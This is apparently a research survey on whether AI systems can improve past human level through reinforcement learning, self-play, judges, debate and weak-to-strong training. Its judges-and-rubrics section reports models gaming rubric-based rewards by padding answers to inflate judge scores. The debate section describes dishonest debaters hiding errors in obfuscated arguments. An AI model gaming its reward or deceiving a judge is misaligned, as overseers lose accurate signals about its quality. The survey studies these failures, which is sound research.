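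Another reply was that the starting models were guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the starting model on AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the starting model's training data. Training made only a small difference on two easier tests and brought no improvement on Minerva.

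Guessing explains part of the original result, but probably not all of it. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck. They also read the starting model's solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six. Wen and colleagues graded the reasoning with a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They ran it several times on each solution and inspected some solutions by hand, but such a model may still give higher grades to reasoning that resembles its own.

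### Experiments with a known starting point

With ordinary language models, nobody can be sure what was in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on an artificial language with known rules. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens. Many strings were too long to reduce within this limit by applying one rule at a time.

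On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine several rules, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts never appeared as single steps in the pretraining data.

Imitating successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. A successful attempt may include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

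This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model practically never produces. But the problems were hard mainly because of the length limit, and the pretrained network might have solved some of them if it had been allowed to write more. The same method worked with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, for simplifying logic circuits. The model learned to apply one kind of shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required.

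A system learning from its own output needs a first success to build on. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models. The third improved to 48% on the first attempt, and according to its records, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems beforehand.

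A hundred worked examples of mixed problems were enough to get the other two started. In one of them, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 from 6% to 45% and pass@64 from 18% to 48%. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning creates compound skills only when a model already has the component skills. Qu's result suggests that having those skills may not be enough.

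The same thing happens on real mathematics problems, where, as in R1-Zero's training, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems just beyond the reach of five models, using 20 in each of three rounds, and added a few solutions written by a stronger teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. A little outside information can therefore make a large difference, but a model trained this way isn't learning from its own output alone.

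Earlier training also affects what reinforcement learning does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics problems. When they first trained the same models on worked solutions, as developers often do, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore depend partly on the training that came before reinforcement learning, although 32 attempts are too few to rule out a crossover with more attempts.

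Agents that use tools may also have more to gain, because they can build on what they find during each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the original did not and failed one that the original solved. If training had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the trained agent would occur 11% of the time.

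The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A search agent solved 77 questions before any training, 81 after reinforcement learning, and 73 after imitating expert searches on the same training problems. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for another search agent, which did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16. But in the earlier experiments, starting models often needed more than 16 attempts to match the trained ones.

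In two studies, skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to some new kinds of problems but not others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could arrange operations in ways they had not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the score on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but usually added only about 6 points on problems that combined two skills. Scores on problems that needed a different strategy stayed near zero.

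Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has into procedures it almost never used before, provided the model occasionally succeeds by chance. The model often loses some rarely used solutions during this training.

### Sharpening

In these experiments, a check from outside the model decided which answers were right. A model can also improve with no outside check at all. In 2024 Audrey Huang and colleagues explained this as sharpening. The model scores its own answers, and training makes it produce the highest-scoring one directly. In the simplest case, the score is the probability that the model already gives to the whole answer:

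$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\, \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the question and $y$ a possible answer.
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to that answer.
- $y^*(x)$ is the answer that the sharpened model should almost always give.

Much like a low sampling temperature, this raises accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is right and lowers it on the others.

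This process gives the model no new information about the world. The model uses computation to search for its own best answer, and training lets it produce that answer later without repeating the search. The search takes more computation when the model rarely produces $y^*$, but Huang and colleagues showed that methods that explore deliberately can sometimes find it in fewer attempts than random sampling.

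There is strong evidence that some published gains come from ability the model already had. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reviews the dispute and notes that researchers improved Qwen2.5-Math's mathematics scores with spurious rewards, which had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The same method did little for most other model families, so Qwen models alone are a poor basis for general conclusions.

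### The gap between producing and checking

A model can score its answers in better ways than by their probability. It can reread a solution and look for mistakes. This helps only if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Yuda Song and colleagues measured the difference in 2024 as

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers the model keeps} - \text{accuracy of all its answers}$$

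Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. The model reviews its own answers and accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 32% of all answers are right and accepted, and 24% are wrong and accepted, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. That is 17 points more than among all answers, and a model that trains on the accepted ones can improve by about that much.

The next round is harder. If the review always makes the same mistakes, the improved model mostly produces answers that pass, including wrong ones. The review then has nothing left to reject, and the gap shrinks to zero at an accuracy of 57%.

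Song and colleagues found that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the computing power used in pretraining. But it was close to zero for factual questions, since a model that can't produce the correct date can't check one either. In Sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving, only the largest models had a useful gap. Repeated self-improvement stopped helping after two or three rounds, and the models' answers became less varied.

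Later results fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement describes a method that starts with unlabelled questions and trains a model on solutions that pass its own review. The method improved results in mathematics, science and programming. But the survey also cites models for images and text that became more self-consistent while paying less attention to the images. In a study of literary translation by nine models, rounds of self-revision mainly improved style and did less for faithfulness to the original.

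A good outside check does not guarantee stable progress either. In one case in the survey, a model's first-attempt score in programming rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward came from real tests. Overall, the survey concludes that methods improve more reliably with stronger checks, ranking proof checkers as the strongest and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest.

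### Self-play without outside data

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, carries AlphaGo Zero's self-play over to computer programs. One language model both invents the problems and solves them:

1. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output.
2. The system hides one of the three. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives the output, or write a program that fits several examples.
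3. The interpreter checks the answer, and the model gets a reward if it is right.
4. The model also gets a reward for inventing the problem, which depends on the share $s$ of attempts that solve it:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem gets no reward if none of the model's attempts solve it or if all of them do. The best problems are ones the model rarely solves, so the problems should become harder as the model improves.

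Training used no problems written by people, yet the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics tests rose by about 10 points, to slightly above that of comparable models trained on problems that people had selected. The gain was about 6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13 for one with 14 billion. But the starting models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, and the interpreter provided an outside check by supplying results that the model could not have predicted with certainty.

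R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no interpreter. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, but only to 49.1% after two more rounds. As the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, so the system was increasingly training on its own mistakes.

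Other researchers have responded by giving the system outside information. In SPICE, also from 2025, the copy of the model that writes the questions can read documents that the solver cannot see. The documents supply new topics and reliable answers, and the system improved more with them than without them.

### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind asked in 2024 what a closed system would need in order to keep improving. He argued that it could master any ability in principle if it met three conditions:

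- The feedback is informative enough, and stays in line with what outside observers actually want.
- The system's experience covers a broad enough range of possibilities.
- The system has enough capacity and computing power.

These conditions are general enough to be hard to dispute, but they help explain why particular systems stall. R-Zero lacked good feedback because majority votes became less reliable as the questions became more useful. Absolute Zero had excellent feedback, but only about what short programs do, so nothing in its loop could show whether it was getting better at history or medicine. Schaul proposed having systems play many language games, each with its own way of keeping score, but somebody would still have to make sure the scores reflect what people care about.

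Most of the pass@k experiments test the coverage condition. Qu's models had nearly perfect feedback and knew both operations, but two of them never came across a mixed solution. The losses that Wu and colleagues measured are also failures of coverage, since a model that stops producing rare solutions has less to learn from in later rounds. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem partly because its tree search was designed to try moves it had seldom played. Language models usually explore only by sampling from their own output distribution, which training steadily narrows.

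Capacity is harder to judge, because nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The gains from Absolute Zero grew with model size, and so did the gap that Song and colleagues measured, so results from small models may be too pessimistic. The mathematical results of 2026 also make it hard to believe that the strongest systems can only repeat what people have written. But their developers have not published pass@k results for the same models before reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that ability came from pretraining.

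## Whether gains on tasks with clear answers spread to all others

Reinforcement learning is most effective when answers can be checked as right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. But no test suite can determine whether a legal opinion is sound or a short story is good. If training on checkable tasks also makes a model better at everything else, developers could reach general capability mainly by training on proofs and programs. If it doesn't, they need another way to evaluate answers in other fields, one that still works after the system becomes better than the people who judge it.

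### What training on mathematics and code does elsewhere

How a model learns mathematics affects what happens to its other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used only mathematics problems to train copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Another learned to imitate the worked solutions of a larger model. Their scores, in percent, were:

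| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not lower scores on any of these tests, and it improved programming substantially. The model trained by imitation got worse at three of the other four skills. The jump in planning is probably less impressive than it looks, because both methods produced it. This suggests that the starting model could already plan to some extent but often failed to answer in a usable form. The gain in medicine was only 2.6 points, compared with 43 in competition mathematics.

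*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less encouraging results. It compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 tests, including some in law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in the others. One of the Absolute Zero models, which learn from programming problems they invent, gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere.

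Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects helped with mathematics and programming, but the gains did not spread well from one knowledge-heavy subject to another. Hu and colleagues think skills carry over when two fields require similar reasoning. Proofs and programs both follow fixed logical steps, while a lawyer has to interpret long documents and weigh conflicting evidence.

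The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of Hu and colleagues' starting models could already follow instructions, so they had less to gain from learning to answer questions properly.

Neither study separates the effect of the problems from the effect of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them independently. They trained a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems or ordinary chatbot requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The reward model never saw the correct answers.

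| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics with a judge | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests with a judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation about half as much as training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from many subjects, scored 30.3 on conversation, which did not close the gap. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics kept a small advantage only on the hardest competition problems.

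This comparison is weakened by its use of another language model to grade the conversations, since that model may favor the same kinds of responses as the judge used in training. The gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting, but that test used the same grader. All three kinds of training also improved programming by similar amounts, which suggests that much of the improvement came from ability the pretrained model already had.

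Mathematics may also be a poor field to train on if the aim is transfer. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models, each on 1,000 problems from one of six fields with checkable answers. Training on tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Training on a random mixture of all six fields beat training on any one field on every test, so developers can make up for weak transfer by training on more kinds of task.

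The experiment with the largest model hints at what does carry over. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on only 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one that includes system administration, security and scientific computing, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On a set of 20 projects that take hours each, it completed five instead of one, though its training included no tasks that long.

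The untrained model had mostly failed narrowly. On one benchmark, the median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. The model would drop a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break something that used to work or rely on an assumption it had not checked. After training, it did these things less often. Mehta and colleagues concluded that it had learned how to finish work rather than gained new knowledge. An earlier experiment by the same group supports this. Training a model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its score on a software benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%.

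Careful working habits would also help a lawyer or a doctor, but all six tests in the main experiment were programming or command-line tasks. The researchers also work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Taken together, the experiments suggest that habits and reasoning procedures spread more easily than knowledge of a subject or a sense of what makes an answer good. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers do not publish comparable results.

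### Whether scores rise together

If skills spread easily, a model that is good at one thing should be good at others. Epoch AI's capabilities index assumes roughly this. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the method gives each model $m$ a single capability $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

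Here $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

A single number per model fits the models' test scores well. Epoch AI ranked models on each of its tests and found that the median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores on 12 tests, four of which imitate paid work.

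Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either case.

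Zhu's data give some support to the contingent explanation. A model's release date alone explains about half of the variation in the common factor, as one would expect if newer models had benefited from more work on every kind of task. Three factors also predicted a model's score on a test left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did, although one factor was better with some prediction methods.

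Epoch AI found a second, weaker component in its own data, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. For their general level, these models were better than expected at acting as agents, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern matched Anthropic's known priorities, so improvement in one area had apparently not raised the others equally.

The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure is based on four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), the creativity scores of 83 models shared a factor that remained after the researchers controlled for abstract reasoning. If creativity is partly separate from reasoning, better reasoning alone may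 not make a model a good writer.

Models can also have odd weaknesses despite a strong overall correlation. VentureBeat quotes researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), who pointed out in 2026 that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "still can't reliably tell time".

Developers may not need gains to spread from one kind of task to another. They can keep adding kinds of training task until little is left out, and Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this. But they would have to pay for each improvement separately, so progress would depend on continued investment. They would also need a way to score each new kind of task.

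### Judges, rubrics and self-assessment

Chen and colleagues arrange the available signals by how far one can trust them:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A proof checker | Few tasks can be stated precisely enough |
| Running the work | A test suite | A program can pass and still be wrong |
| A trained judge | A model that grades essays | It is only as good as its own understanding |
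| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its answer | It rewards confident mistakes |

Signals lower in the table apply to more tasks but are less reliable. Chen and colleagues call the link between stronger signals and stronger self-improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

When language models act as judges, their verdicts match people's about 80% of the time, according to research the survey cites. They also tend to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. On harder questions their errors can be one-sided, as when twelve leading models consistently overrated the soundness of research proposals that expert reviewers had already rated.

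A rubric makes an answer easier to judge by dividing the task into separate criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer names the likely cause, mentions a dangerous alternative and explains when the patient should seek help. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Training against rubrics works at first but can later make a model worse. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's score and a more trustworthy score rose together for about 240 steps. The trustworthy score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than at step 240. In a science experiment, the trustworthy score fell 22 points from its peak.

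The choice of criteria may be partly responsible. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing everything it should leave out, so a model can collect points by mentioning more things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found the problem using a set of rubrics in which only 8.6% of the criteria covered things to leave out. Its replication (2026), on a set with 22.5% such criteria, showed milder versions of the same patterns.

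Developers can reduce the damage by relying less on the judge when its scores are doubtful. In *STAR-GRPO* (2026), a model trained the ordinary way scored 0.564 with the judge used in training but only 0.271 with an independent judge. When doubtful scores were given less influence, the training judge's score fell to 0.549 and the independent judge's rose to 0.317, which narrowed the gap but left most of it.

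Strong optimisation tends to exploit the flaws in any automated judge, so a judge that is good enough for a short training run may be useless in a long one. Yin and colleagues succeeded with a judge, but they trained for only 60 rounds. Developers can stop training early, replace the judge or have people re-examine its decisions, but human review works only while people can still recognise a better answer.

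### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way for people to judge answers they could not have found themselves. Two copies of a model give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both copies to win, as in self-play at Go. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

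Suppose an accountant has to check the total of 1,048,576 invoices but has time to look at only one. One debater states the total and a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. A second debater points to a wrong one, and the first has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single invoice is left, so the accountant has to check only 20 additions and one invoice instead of adding up more than a million amounts.

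The general argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. A judge with limited time can answer only fairly easy questions alone. If one expert supplies a proof, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. With two competing experts, the judge can settle any question of the form

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\cdots\,\forall x_n:\ \varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

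This formula is true if there is a first move $x_1$ such that, for every reply $x_2$, there is a further move $x_3$, and so on, that makes the statement $\varphi$ true at the end. One debater chooses the moves marked $\exists$ ("there is") and the opponent chooses those marked $\forall$ ("for every"). The judge only has to evaluate $\varphi$ once, for the moves the debaters chose. Every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, can be put in this form. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE and believe it is far larger than NP.

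Like amplification, debate relies on breaking a hard question into parts, but the judge follows only one branch of the resulting tree of questions. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always judges the final step correctly. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a further difficulty, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with an error somewhere in it, and an honest opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error.

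The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a weak classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing them.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning. The mixed results matter because a system more capable than its builders would often have an advantage in reasoning.

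### Weak-to-strong training

Another possibility is that a strong system can learn the right lesson from a teacher who is often wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting a small model take the place of the human builders:

1. They trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a task with correct answers.
2. The weak model answered new questions, making many mistakes.
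3. They trained a strong model, GPT-4, on these flawed answers.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model taught by weak}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model taught correctly}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when taught with correct answers but 75% when taught by the weak model, the share of the gap recovered is one half. A share of zero would mean that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher.

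On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's. A strong model seems to recognise the task its teacher is attempting, and it has already learned from pretraining how to do it better.

The share was much lower on other tasks. It was close to zero on chess puzzles when the teacher was far weaker than the student, and only about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A judge for open-ended work has to predict such preferences, so the method was weak where builders would most need it.

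The experiment may also have been too easy. GPT-4's pretraining data contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, but nobody has written examples of work beyond human ability. A model that predicts human writing well might also learn its human teachers' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 learned a small model's mistakes.

More recent results are mixed. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues dropped the teacher and had a model search for a set of answers that were consistent with each other and easy to predict from one another. In several tests, including one on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, training on these answers worked as well as training on correct ones. But the method can only bring out concepts the model already has, and would not reveal, for example, that a particular user likes poems about the sun.

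Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. They assumed the stronger model was rated 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger player in a game such as chess would be expected to score about 91%. The overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debates but only about 10% when it had to find a flaw hidden in a program. Anthropic's Claude agents also worked on weak-to-strong training in 2026, and closed nearly all of the performance gap on small models.

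### The evaluation problem

Even if each of these methods works on some tasks, builders still have to find out whether the system is improving overall. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to design a finite, practical test that measures general ability beyond the human level rather than skill at separate tasks. The Legg–Hutter score is general enough, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

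Ordinary tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, and people cannot write an answer key for questions they cannot answer. Testing is already difficult below the superhuman level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than the tests that measure it.

Genewein and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. One is to generate tests automatically, for instance by having systems compete or set each other problems. Ratings from competition can rise past the human level, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go. But each rating applies to one game, and somebody would have to show that a given set of games represents general ability. The other is to give systems an open-ended goal that seems to require general ability, such as making scientific progress. Feedback on such goals is sparse, so evaluation is slow and progress is noisy.

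### Real-world outcomes as checks

An optimist can reply, as Silver and Sutton did, that the world provides checks. An experiment works or fails, customers buy a product or don't, and a forecast comes true or doesn't.

Ding and Wang make a version of this argument for commerce. A cleared payment, a delivered shipment or a part that meets its specification can confirm that an agent did its job, and existing markets produce enormous numbers of these signals. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs such markets and would benefit if the argument were right. They limit their claim to tasks that economic, physical or contractual outcomes can verify, which leaves out most of philosophy and much of art.

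These checks take far longer than checks by a computer program. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million graded answers. A laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments a day would need more than 14 years to produce as many results.

They are also noisy. Suppose 5% of visitors to a shop's website buy something, and a system proposes a new design that would raise this to 5.5%. The shop would have to show each design to about 31,000 visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the same standard, it takes roughly 1,400 yes-or-no questions per forecaster to distinguish one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 65% of the time. The number would be higher if many of the questions depended on the same event, such as an election. Forecasts about the next decade also take a decade to check, however many questions are asked.

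Noise is less of a problem when improvements are large. A small trial is enough to show that a drug works if it cures nearly everyone with a fatal disease. Similarly, a system far better than its builders might be easier to recognise than one that is only slightly better.

Builders may not need a real outcome for every attempt. They could train mainly with a fast judge and use occasional outcomes to correct it. One study that Chen and colleagues review suggests that a little outside feedback can help. Models that criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback made fewer and fewer substantive changes, but adding a single verification step in the third round led them to make substantive changes again. The study tested revising answers, not training, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

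## Whether a system trained on human concepts can form new ones

A system might learn from its own output and apply skills from one field in another, yet still work only with concepts that people gave it. Physics advanced partly because people invented concepts such as force, energy and entropy, which let them ask questions that nobody could have stated before. A model that can only rearrange existing concepts might exceed people in speed and memory but never make this kind of advance.

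### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. People arrived at the concept of force by watching and handling things, and then wrote about it. A language model learns the word from countless examples of its correct use, so it can apply the concept without having had to discover it. On this view, the rapid rise in test scores shows that models have mastered what people have already worked out, and is little reason to expect equally rapid progress beyond it.

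The hypothesis comes from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which is mainly about whether AI can be conscious. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they amount to a computation only after someone decides, for example, that voltages above a certain level count as 1 and those below it as 0. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that this "mapmaker" must choose what counts as a state, an input and an output, because the physical facts don't settle it. Lerchner argues that only an agent with experiences can make these choices. If so, computation alone cannot draw new concepts from the world.

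That last step is doubtful even if the rest is right, because a machine without experiences could still sort measurements into categories that predict better than any existing concept, and people could give those categories meaning afterwards.

Scientific American describes a case close to this. MELVIN, a program that the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues used to design quantum experiments, found a way to produce complex states without being given the rules for doing so. Krenn eventually realised that the program had rediscovered a type of arrangement from the early 1990s and used it to solve a much harder problem. The physicists, not the program, drew the general idea from the design, which they could do immediately once they understood it.

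Genewein and colleagues regard the barrier as an open question. They add that even if the barrier kept each system near human level, a large group of systems might still far exceed that level.

### Models trained only on old texts

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual number of tokens, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. The researchers think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

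One possible test is whether a model can get from Newton's concepts to Einstein's without new observations. People did not do this. Physicists spent the two centuries between Newton and Einstein measuring electricity, light and the orbits of planets, so a model's failure would not distinguish it from a scholar in 1680 who had only a library to work from.

A fairer test would require only one step and give the system the evidence available at the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and linked gravity to acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

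Ordinary models are unsuitable for this test because telling them to ignore what they know about later events does not work reliably, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers therefore train "vintage" models from scratch on text from before a set date. The model in wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* is the closest to the thought experiment. It was trained on 306 English texts written before 1543, the year Copernicus published his theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. But it has only 17.7 million parameters, far too few for its failures to be much evidence that models can't form new concepts.

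One of the largest vintage models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether such models could learn to program, although the models' training text predates digital computers. They showed the models a few Python programs and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example.

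In the most interesting success, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but people had this concept long before 1931.

Levine and colleagues also suggested testing whether vintage models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, but did not report any results. A success would be hard to interpret because later knowledge leaks into the training data, for example through modern introductions to old books. Such leaks gave talkie information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes how to look for them by testing models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025.

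A failure would be hard to interpret too. Old books have to be scanned, and models trained on the raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than the systems that now prove major theorems.

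Some results are weaker evidence than they seem that a system can't form concepts beyond those it was trained on. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a language model trained on classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of Qing-dynasty manufacturing quotas, and artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. But the model had only the words themselves to go on, and a Qing official who had never heard of the internet would also have had to guess.

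### Finding concepts in measurements

Researchers can test concept formation more directly by giving a system measurements instead of text. Kepler described the shape and timing of the planets' orbits, and Newton later explained them with a single law of force. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted the positions of planets very accurately. But when they trained it further to give the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravitation for each part of the data. The model had learned many separate rules of thumb that predicted well.

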